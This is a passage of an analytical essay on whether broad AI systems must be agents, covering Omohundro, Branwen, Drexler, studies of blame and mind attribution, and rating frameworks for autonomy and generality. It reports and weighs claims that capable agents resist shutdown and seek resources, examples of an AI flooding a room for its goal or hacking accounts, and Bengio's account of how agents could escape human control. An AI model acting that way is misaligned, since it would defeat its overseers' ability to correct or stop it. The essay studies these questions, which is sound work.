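Later summaries often repeat the conclusion without the definition. *Basic AI drive*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, says that "virtually any AI system" is expected to have such a drive by default. Someone who reads "AI system" in the ordinary sense will think Omohundro showed that chatbots and film recommenders tend to protect themselves. Omohundro was partly responsible for this misreading, because he told the conference that his argument covered all the systems discussed there.

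By 2013 Omohundro was giving a reason to expect agents. He wrote in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. This is a better basis for the argument than a definition, because we can check whether the pressures exist and how strong they are.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest case that capable systems will become agents. Part of the case is economic, since people usually want a result and settle for advice when they can't get it. A driver who asks Google Maps for directions, for example, would rather arrive without driving.

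Checking also takes time, and this delay matters more as programs get faster. Suppose a program takes one minute to calculate a decision and a person takes another minute to check it. Removing the person halves the time. Now suppose engineers make the program 100 times faster. A decision takes 60.6 seconds with the check, just over half the original time, but only 0.6 seconds without it. An owner who at first thought the check worth keeping may later drop it, even if it is as useful as ever.

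Human review may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who rarely overrule a program can also lose the skill to do so.

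*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues that driverless taxis need considerable autonomy, and that this reduces human control. A passenger could not specify every action of the journey in advance, and the car has no time to consult anyone when it has to avoid an accident. A driverless taxi is a narrow system, however, so the argument is a reason to build agents, whether narrow or general. It supports expecting *general* agents in particular only because general systems can take on more of the tasks for which acting is useful.

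Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a program has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000 from answers to questions like "Is it above 500?" If it chooses the questions, it can halve the range each time and needs only ten. If the questions are picked at random, it usually has to wait for the two whose cutoffs fall just either side of the number, which takes about 1,500 answers on average. Choosing what to learn from can therefore help far more than extra data.

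He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to report, so it can match the tool where acting is useless and do better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act, as Branwen notes. The proof compares performance but not safety, which was Karnofsky's reason for preferring tools. An agent that performs better on average may still be a bad choice if its rare mistakes are disastrous.

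Branwen uses "agency" broadly in this part of the essay, to include a neural network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on and a program's choice of how long to train. Such a program pursues a goal in a thin sense, because it selects actions to reach an outcome, but a person may still decide what to do with everything it reports. The program that guesses numbers can only ask questions. The conclusion that capable systems will act on the world therefore needs a further premise, that choices inside the calculation tend to lead to choices outside it. Branwen's reason for this premise is that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. Google Maps, for example, changes the traffic it predicts because so many drivers follow its routes.

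Karnofsky's own proposals would let a tool gradually become an agent. He thought that once a tool's suggestions about what data to collect had proved reliable, its developers could let it skip some of the human reviews. Each such step is sensible, but if the developers repeat it often enough, the tool will end up collecting its data as an agent.

In 2021 Branwen went further and suggested that agency appears by default. He compared it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that a computer can, which designers sometimes give a system by accident. The card game *Magic: The Gathering* is Turing-complete, although its designers only wanted a good game. On this view, keeping agency out of a capable system takes more effort than putting it in. The evidence was that language models trained only to predict text could play the part of an agent. A model that can continue a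 story about a burglar can also write the burglar's next plan. This makes it easy to build an agent from a text predictor, but somebody still has to connect the plan to software that carries it out and ask the model for the next step, as Tallinn's "master" program would.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) rejected the assumption that a system with very broad abilities must be an agent. He observed that researchers studying superintelligence usually imagine AI as a rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed instead to think of AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, and called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

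His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), set out the reasoning. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks such as designing and testing programs. AI can automate those tasks too, and a request for a new ability then leads to a new service. Suppose a hospital needs a program to read scans from a new kind of machine. One service collects examples, another trains a program on them and a third looks for errors, after which the hospital decides whether to use the program. The collection of services can come to cover any task that people request, although no single program has to do everything. In Drexler's words, "automated service development is general intelligence".

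In Drexler's model, the collection of services as a whole is general, and some of the services in it can be agents. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his view that agents are one class of product and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". For example, a customer can order a service that flies an aeroplane, which will be a narrow agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk, describes his model as replacing "general, agentic systems" with "narrow, task-specific systems". That is a fair summary of his forecast, but the paired adjectives make it easy to miss that a task-specific system can be an agent and that the general collection need not be one.

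People may not be satisfied with services. A company that wants a new drug can order each step of the work, but someone who just wants to be richer may prefer a single system that looks for ways to make money without further instructions, which no fixed list of services does. Someone could also build a program that pursues a goal by ordering services from all the others, which would turn much of the collection into one agent. Drexler's model shows that broad ability without a general agent is coherent, but people may still choose to build one.

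His forecast that breadth would come from many bounded programs was less accurate. OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after his report, and breadth then came mainly from single models of this kind. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed very differently from anything he anticipated. This did not weaken the case against treating generality as agency, since a chatbot that answers questions on every subject and then waits is an even simpler example of breadth without much goal pursuit.

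### The predictions in 2023 and 2026

In online discussions in 2023, several people disagreed about who had won the 2012 dispute. One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Branwen was winning in the end because companies were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side expected, with single systems useful for many things, yet was "extremely non-agentic". This writer would have expected so much general ability to require agency. A third expected development to lead to general agents by default, and promised to admit a serious mistake if, five years later, the leading systems could not take long series of actions without people.

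By late 2026, less than three years later, language models regularly work as agents on long tasks, especially in software, where they run a program, read the error message and try again many times without help. This development supports some claims in the dispute more than others.

| Claim | Evidence from 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| A broad system can run as a tool (Karnofsky) | Strongly supports it: chatbots, and agents that wait for approval |
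| Broad systems will mostly stay tools (a natural reading of Karnofsky's "default picture") | Supports it at first, then counts against it |
| Owners will want agents (Omohundro, Branwen) | Strongly supports it |
| Broad ability requires agency | Counts against it: the models of 2023 were broad before they were good agents |
| Acting makes systems more capable (Branwen) | Supports it in part |
| Capable agents will protect themselves and seek resources (Omohundro) | Not tested by the spread of agents alone |

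The evidence only partly supports the claim about learning, because the models acquired most of their breadth by predicting text that people had written. Developers have since improved the models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which fits Branwen's argument. But the models were already broad before this training, so acting cannot have been a condition for their breadth.

The spread of agents also does little to confirm Omohundro's drives. An agent that spends a day repairing software pursues a goal by his definition, but that does not show it would resist being switched off. A standard example in writing about AI safety is a machine told to fill a cauldron, which floods the room to make slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. In the 2023 discussions, one writer pointed out that language models usually understood such requests with common sense and did not go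 to extremes. This is evidence against the assumption that a general agent will maximise some simple quantity. The same writer acknowledged that it does not show that an agent with common sense would never seek power.

The preference for agents does not refute Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer either, since people may prefer agents for reasons other than safety. In his 2012 post, he considered a race to build agents and argued that a programmer who ignored ordinary caution to gain power would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theories. He wanted security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A prediction about what people will do cannot settle whether they should follow that advice.

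### From "not autonomous" to "not general"

Some critics reverse the inference and argue that current AI is not general because it is not autonomous. The argument is valid under a definition that requires autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, but it leaves open how many kinds of task the system can do.

Roitblat (2025) gives a better version of the argument in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He argues that language models are not capable of "the kind of autonomy" that general intelligence needs, because people do most of the work. People choose the problem, put it into a suitable form, design the network and supply the training data. The model only does simple computations, such as gradually adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt".

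Roitblat's objection is about breadth, in particular whether a system can handle problems that nobody has prepared for it. "Autonomy" here has little to do with acting without approval, since a system could ask permission at every step and still work out for itself what the problem was, so he does not equivocate. The objection can also be tested, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the goal, show that a model can now do a good deal of this. People still built and trained Astra, but people also raise and educate children, and nobody takes this as proof that adults lack general intelligence.

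Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego reject the inference outright in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a Comment in *Nature*. They argue that by reasonable standards current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the article, reports that they define it by breadth (abilities in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They compare models with individual people, none of whom can do everything.

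The researchers rank the evidence in three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal results in academic olympiads and the ability to solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had met the lower two. They also argue that a general intelligence does not need a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without becoming any less intelligent.

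Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues accept that AI systems are becoming more autonomous but hold that this "does not contribute to their intelligence". This seems to contradict Branwen's argument that acting makes systems more intelligent, but the two are compatible if Chen and colleagues are describing what intelligence consists of and Branwen is describing what produces it. Sleeping well may help a student learn mathematics, though it is not part of mathematical ability. Similarly, a system that learned by acting could keep its abilities after its developers restricted it to answering questions. If Chen and colleagues meant that acting never helps a system learn, however, the number-guessing example shows that they are wrong.

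Autonomy is still just as important when they separate it from intelligence. Johnson quotes David Danks, one of the four, on the ethical and social problems of systems that affect the world "without being mediated through a human". Those problems would arise even with a program that could only trade, and they become more varied as autonomous systems learn to do more kinds of work.

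## Whether the words change what people conclude

Philosophers and researchers write down the steps of their arguments, but someone who reads in a headline that an "agent" did something may go from believing that it pursues goals to believing that it has a mind without noticing the inference. Several teams have tested parts of this by describing an AI system in different ways and recording what people believed about it or whom they blamed.

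### One artwork by a tool or an agent

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a neural network, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's said the portrait "was created by an artificial intelligence", but a Paris art collective had selected and printed the image, apparently with code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who received none of the money.

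The sale prompted Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, to test how such language affects credit. In their second study, about 320 people read a story about how an AI artwork was made. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist acting independently. The readers then rated how responsible everyone involved was and divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans.

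Readers of the agent version rated the AI as more human-like and more responsible, each by about 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the test statistics. They held the human artist less responsible, by about 0.4, and gave the artist a smaller share of the money, by about 0.6. They assigned more responsibility and more money to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. Describing the AI as an agent therefore moved credit from the person who used the system to the person who built it.

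The researchers acknowledged that the agent version differed from the tool version both in describing the AI as acting independently and in using human-like language about it. They noted that people who describe an AI as making decisions will often also say that it has desires. The agent version therefore already combined pursuing goals with having a mind, so the experiment cannot show whether readers inferred one from the other or just believed what they read. The two versions also gave different accounts of who did the work, which is a good reason for readers to divide the credit differently.

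In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) described the same events in two versions that differed mainly in grammar. They had 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a home cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 in the first version and 49 in the second.

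Petersen and Almor found that students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when it was the grammatical agent. In their statistical model, the agent wording also reduced the company's responsibility, but the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72 against 69). This is weak evidence that grammar alone changes whom people blame. The two versions also differed in more than grammar, because the agent version mentioned what the AI "knew" and the other referred to the company's data.

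### Blame without a mind

People may have good reasons to blame a system that acts on its own more than one that follows orders, so a change in blame does not by itself show a faulty inference. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, examined this by changing what the AI did. In their stories, an AI hacks into bank accounts to make money, and the versions differ in who chose the goal and who chose the hacking. About 160 people each read one version and rated how much the AI and its user were to blame, from 0 to 100.

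| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chooses the goal, and the AI chooses the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both | 73 | 49 |

Readers blamed whoever chose the hacking, which seems sensible. They blamed an AI that also chose its own goal no more than one that chose only the method, so they did not treat every increase in autonomy as important.

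Carro and Lagnado found that people gave a blame rating of 87 to a human who ordered an AI to hack the accounts, but only 57 to an AI that ordered a human to do so. This gap suggests that people who read that an AI gave the orders did not simply picture a human mind behind them.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a change of wording. They described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, a phrase that combines Karnofsky's two terms. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. The two figures come from separate groups of volunteers in different experiments, so some of the drop may be due to differences between the groups.

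*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people who blame an AI also credit it with a mind. Its 199 participants acted as jurors in stories about harm that involved AI, such as a faked kidnapping or lost business data. Of the 190 who answered enough comprehension questions correctly, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI. The amount of fault was at most weakly correlated with how far they thought the AI systems they used could plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted data "without checking with anyone first", a complaint about autonomy that someone could also make about a machine that felt nothing. But the questions about minds concerned the systems participants used every day,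 so jurors may have thought differently about the AI in the story.

Blaming the AI still had consequences for people. When the researchers explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, jurors had to reassign its share. One juror had assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The juror then changed this to 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, which left the company with less fault than before. In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. In 26 cases the victim or the user received more fault than they would have if everyone's share had increased proportionally. A victim with a larger share of the fault receives less compensation.

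### Ten names for a machine

To learn whether a name changes what people believe about a system, researchers have to ask about those beliefs as well as about blame. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", without describing any system. Participants rated what they associated with the term on several scales.

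Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, especially "computer" and "computer program". The choice of term accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in ratings of human-likeness and about 18 per cent in ratings of general competence. But when participants judged whether each system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or evaluating job interviews, no term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence". The largest gap was 0.14 on a five-point scale. The researchers suspected that comparing each system with a human made participants think of all ten as "not a human", which could have hidden some differences.

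In a second experiment, 622 people read about a workplace decision made by either a human manager or a system with one of six names. Overall, readers trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than an "artificial intelligence". When the task was to assign maintenance jobs, they trusted an "artificial intelligence" significantly less than the manager, but did not trust a "computer program" significantly less. Langer and colleagues concluded that a researcher's choice of word could decide whether a study finds that people distrust machines. This is plausible, but the two gaps in trust may be about the same size even though only one was significant.

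### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment that comes closest to testing whether people who see a system as pursuing goals also see it as having a mind. It used three short videos based on Dennett's three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with agency and intentions. The 470 participants watched one video or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from having intentions to feeling tired.

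| | Companion video | Other videos or none |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the video told them. A second study nine months later, with 604 people and ten of the capacities, found the same effect.

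Viewers of the companion video still rated language models near the bottom of the scale for emotions. Their reasoning may also have been sensible, since being told by an apparently informed source that a program is a companion is some reason to think it has feelings. The video combined agency with friendship, so it does not show that merely describing a system as goal-directed would have the same effect.

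People who watched the tool video and people who watched nothing attributed about the same degree of mind to language models, but those who watched the video felt more confident about using them. If this holds generally, calling an AI system a tool will do little to persuade people that it has no mind. In the second study, the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, which may be more useful.

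### What people already believe

In 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 adults in the United States. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds thought that ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so.

A follow-up in 2024 shows how much the conclusion depends on the word "some". Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. About 57 per cent chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6. These answers could fairly be summarised as "most people think ChatGPT might be conscious" or as "most people think ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models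 have 'conscious experiences'* also reports the researchers' warning, about the earlier survey, that non-experts do not understand this kind of consciousness as a psychologist would.

The same 410 people gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for abilities such as memory and planning, but only 12 for feelings such as fear and happiness. So, unlike Lemoine, they mostly credited a system with high ability without concluding that it felt much.

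They also answered questions about which of two countries had more people, and could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. The advice came from earlier human participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed the advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling followed it slightly less often. These were correlations from a factual task, and someone who wanted advice about a divorce might prefer an adviser with feelings.

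People's impressions of consciousness may not depend mainly on displays of ability either. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) cites a survey in which signs that a language model was reflecting on itself or expressing emotion influenced these impressions more than apparent knowledge did. But the same remark could make one respondent think the model was conscious and another more doubtful.

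In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." in their own words, and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up about 10 per cent of answers, as did brains. Search engines made up 9 per cent and assistants 8 per cent, while 1 per cent compared AI to a god and 0.5 per cent to a thief. No single metaphor dominated, and "tool" usually referred to a handy object rather than a system that leaves the decision to a person.

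Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent, while the competence the metaphors implied fell by 8 per cent. If people generally inferred ability from human-likeness, one would expect the two to rise together. But software scored the answers, and it counted a metaphor as human-like if "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is like a teacher" would count, although the person may only have meant that AI knows a lot.

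The metaphors and both consciousness surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered and then waited for the next message. The researchers asked about "AI" or "ChatGPT", so their results do not show what people take "AGI" or "superintelligence" to mean. Federal agencies now use "superintelligence" for all AI.

### A direct test

A direct test would hold the facts about a system fixed, change only its name, and ask about a property that the facts leave open. Suppose everyone reads the same page about a program that translates letters, drafts contracts and diagnoses engine faults. The page does not mention whether the program has feelings or ever acts without a request. Some readers learn that it is a "multi-purpose program", and others that it is "general AI", "strong AI" or a "superintelligence". Everyone then estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely the program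 is to have feelings and how likely it is to take steps nobody asked for.

A difference between the groups would not yet show a mistake, because a name can be evidence. A company that calls its program strong AI might know something about it that the page leaves out. So half the readers in each group should also learn that the researchers drew the name at random from a list. For them the name contains no information about the program, and a careful reader would ignore it. With invented numbers, the estimates for feelings might look like this:

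| | "Multi-purpose program" | "Strong AI" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers know nothing about where the name came from | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Readers know that the researchers drew it at random | 20 | 28 | 8 |

The word alone would account for the eight points in the second row. The other seven would come from readers who treated the name as evidence until they learned that it was not.

The researchers could then ask everyone about the bridging premise, for example whether any program that can do so many kinds of task would take steps nobody asked for. Readers who say yes hold a belief about the world that evidence could correct. If readers say no but still give higher estimates when the program is called "general AI", the label has probably led them to a conclusion that their beliefs do not support.

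It would also help to change a fact for some readers by telling them that the program sends the contracts to clients itself. Carro and Lagnado found that changing who chose the hacking moved the blame assigned to the AI by 27 points. A name that moved estimates by three points would look unimportant by comparison.

If names have effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, as the agent version of the story about the artwork did, each group would need about 175 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference. Testing four names, each with and without the random draw, would require eight groups and 1,400 people, more than twice as many as in the largest of the experiments on wording.

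## Scoring the properties separately and checking an argument

Someone who knows only that a program is "general AI" has to guess its other properties, and the name may mislead them. Several researchers have tried to reduce this guesswork by rating systems on more than one property.

### Levels of performance, breadth and autonomy

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated AI systems on performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does to a given standard). They worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them was Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. They assigned these examples in September 2023:

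| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| Expert | In the top 10 per cent of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
| Exceptional | In the top 1 per cent of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
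| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

From "competent" upwards, the standard compares a system only with people who have the relevant skill. A program's written English, for example, has to match that of literate adults who are fluent in English. This deals with Todd's objection to comparing systems with random adults.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not specify how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 85 of 100 tasks. It is "competent AGI" if the pass mark is 80 tasks, but only "emerging AGI" if the pass mark is 90. They expected the right share to be very high but below 100 per cent, and they left the choice of tasks to a future benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that there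 is no set procedure for revising the levels. The laboratory that wrote the scale also has a role in choosing the benchmarks and certifying the results, although it builds some of the systems the scale would rate. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to supply some of the missing detail by listing human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that earlier efforts lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

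Autonomy has its own scale, based on how a person and an AI system divide the work:

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Using a search engine |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does a substantial part when asked | Having a model summarise documents |
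| 3. Collaborator | The two work as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does smaller parts | Using AI to advance science |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | None yet in 2023 |

Morris and colleagues held that progress in capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people use. Developers might build an AGI and choose not to let it act on its own. Morris and colleagues also wanted definitions of AGI to depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it. On that view, a customer's approval settings could not change whether a system is AGI. OpenAI's Charter leaves open whether they could.

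The scale uses the words "tool" and "agent" but does not measure goal pursuit. It places a sophisticated recommendation program at the "consultant" level because people decide what to watch, even if the program selects its suggestions to keep them watching. The top level, "agent", assumes that the system acts in line with human wishes and knows when to consult someone. A machine that pursued a harmful goal unsupervised would be an agent by Karnofsky's test but not by this definition.

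The framework also ties autonomy more closely to breadth than it needs to. It lists only very advanced general systems as likely to make level 5 autonomy possible, but Morris and colleagues say elsewhere that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be a narrow system.

### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Three of these are autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction; generality, the range of tasks and fields in which an agent works well; and goal complexity, which covers the goals an agent can handle, from one simple aim to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order.

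Efficacy, the fourth dimension, is how much an agent can affect the world. The score depends on the size of its effects and where they occur. An agent with minor effects scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it works through people and 3 if it acts physically. Each step up in the size of the effects adds a point, so an agent that can reshape a physical environment scores 5. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that makes them. The scale reflects something close to Karnofsky's distinction between reporting and executing, but as a difference in degree.

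| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to software | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles are out of date. AlphaGo's famous matches took place in 2016 and 2017, ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. But the profiles still show that the scores can vary separately. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy although it is narrower than either language model. ChatGPT-3.5 is much broader than AlphaGo but less autonomous, because people had to start its tasks and check its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, mainly because it reasoned better and could operate other software. Four systems chosen as illustrations can't establish a general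 trend, but they refute the claim that breadth and autonomy always rise together.

ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity because it could respond sensibly to more complicated requests, although AlphaGo chose every move to raise its chance of winning. The score therefore doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Finding out whether a system fully uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal requires something like the block-building tests of Everitt and colleagues.

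The autonomy scale has a similar problem, because it partly counts tasks. Level 1 is for a system that can automate a single task, level 2 for one that can automate a range of tasks, and level 3 for one that does most tasks independently. Read literally, the scale would give 1 to a program that did its only task with nobody watching, yet AlphaGo gets 3. *Defining AI Agents*, the September 2026 compendium of ways to evaluate agents, points out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define breadth by how many tasks an agent has "mastered" without defining mastery. It suggests borrowing a standard from researchers who study behaviour, who look at how accurate a learner is and how often the learner reaches that accuracy. One could require, for example, 90 per cent accuracy on three occasions in a row.

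The compendium also describes later scales that separate autonomy from capability. Feng and colleagues (2025) rate an agent by the role it leaves for its user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or mere observer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, distinguishes four cases:

- The system recommends, and only a person can act.
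- The system proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves.
- The system acts unless a person stops it.
- The system acts with no human involvement.

Claude Code moves from the second case to the third when a user turns off approval but keeps watching, so the same model can have different levels of autonomy on this scale in one day.

### Three parts of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness is its preference for some outcomes over others. All three come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to escape human control, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most forms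 of loss of control.

Their example of a small preference is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Suppose the evidence in a scan makes a tumour 30 per cent likely. A classifier trained in the standard way does best by reporting 30 per cent. If its designers count each tumour case twice during training, it does best by reporting (2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 46 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that such a classifier has a preference, because its designers made an arbitrary choice between the categories. This notion of preference is wider than choosing actions for their outcomes, since the classifier favours one answer without estimating what that answer will cause.

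Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have no goals and be able to do little except answer questions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, with a probability for each. Another part would use the theories to estimate how likely an answer is. Suppose one theory about a drug has a probability of 70 per cent and implies a 10 per cent risk of liver damage, while another has a probability of 30 per cent and implies a 60 per cent risk. The estimated risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25 per cent. Given the theories and their probabilities, only one answer is correct, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. This is a good reply to Armstrong's worry about tools that choose what to report. In practice a neural network would only approximate the correct answer, and they treat the resulting errors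 as an unsolved problem.

They also accept that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, much as Tallinn's master program would. A user could also ask it for help with a biological weapon. It could help without having goals, so their claim that danger requires all three parts applies to loss of control, not to misuse.

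This scheme has no separate score for breadth. Bengio and colleagues treat a narrow range of knowledge as a limit on intelligence, so a self-driving car can pursue goals and act but still be unlikely to escape human control. They warn, however, that several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence overlap

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the campaigning non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from a combination of properties. The website Keep the Future Human, which presents his 2025 essay of the same name, defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Its home page calls such systems "highly risky" and argues that nobody should build them until their security can be guaranteed. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead. He uses the term more broadly than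 Karnofsky does, to include competent agents that are narrow and controllable.

Aguirre, like Goertzel and Pennachin, includes autonomy in his definition of AGI, so showing that broad systems will become autonomous takes separate evidence, and he offers some. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, a summary of a 2025 interview with him, reports his view that companies were working to combine the three properties and that only humans had combined them so far.

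He also said in the interview that AI systems of the time largely "sit there until you ask them to do something". But a system can wait for a request and then pursue a goal, as Claude Code does. The two accounts of his definition differ on autonomy, which the website explains as independence of action and TWiT explains as the ability to pursue goals independently. A garden sprinkler on a timer acts independently in a small way but doesn't pursue goals.

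| Framework | Breadth | Capability | Goal pursuit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow or general | Five levels above "no AI" | Not scored | Six levels |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 0 to 5 | No separate score | Complexity of goals, 0 to 5 | 0 to 5, with efficacy scored separately |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Part of intelligence | Part of intelligence | One of three parts of agency | Closest to affordances |
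| Keep the Future Human | Generality | Intelligence | Part of autonomy in some accounts | Independence of action |

### Why none of them scores mind

None of the four frameworks has a score for mind, and at least two omit it deliberately. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI or related ideas, including Searle's strong AI, which they rejected as impractical because scientists do not agree on how to determine whether a machine is conscious. They also thought that what a machine can do matters more for its impact than whether it thinks, and is much easier to measure. They allowed that research into the internal workings of models might make other measures possible later. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have mental states like a person's. They point out that a robot can find its way around a room and carry out complex tasks there without having humanlike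 beliefs about the room.

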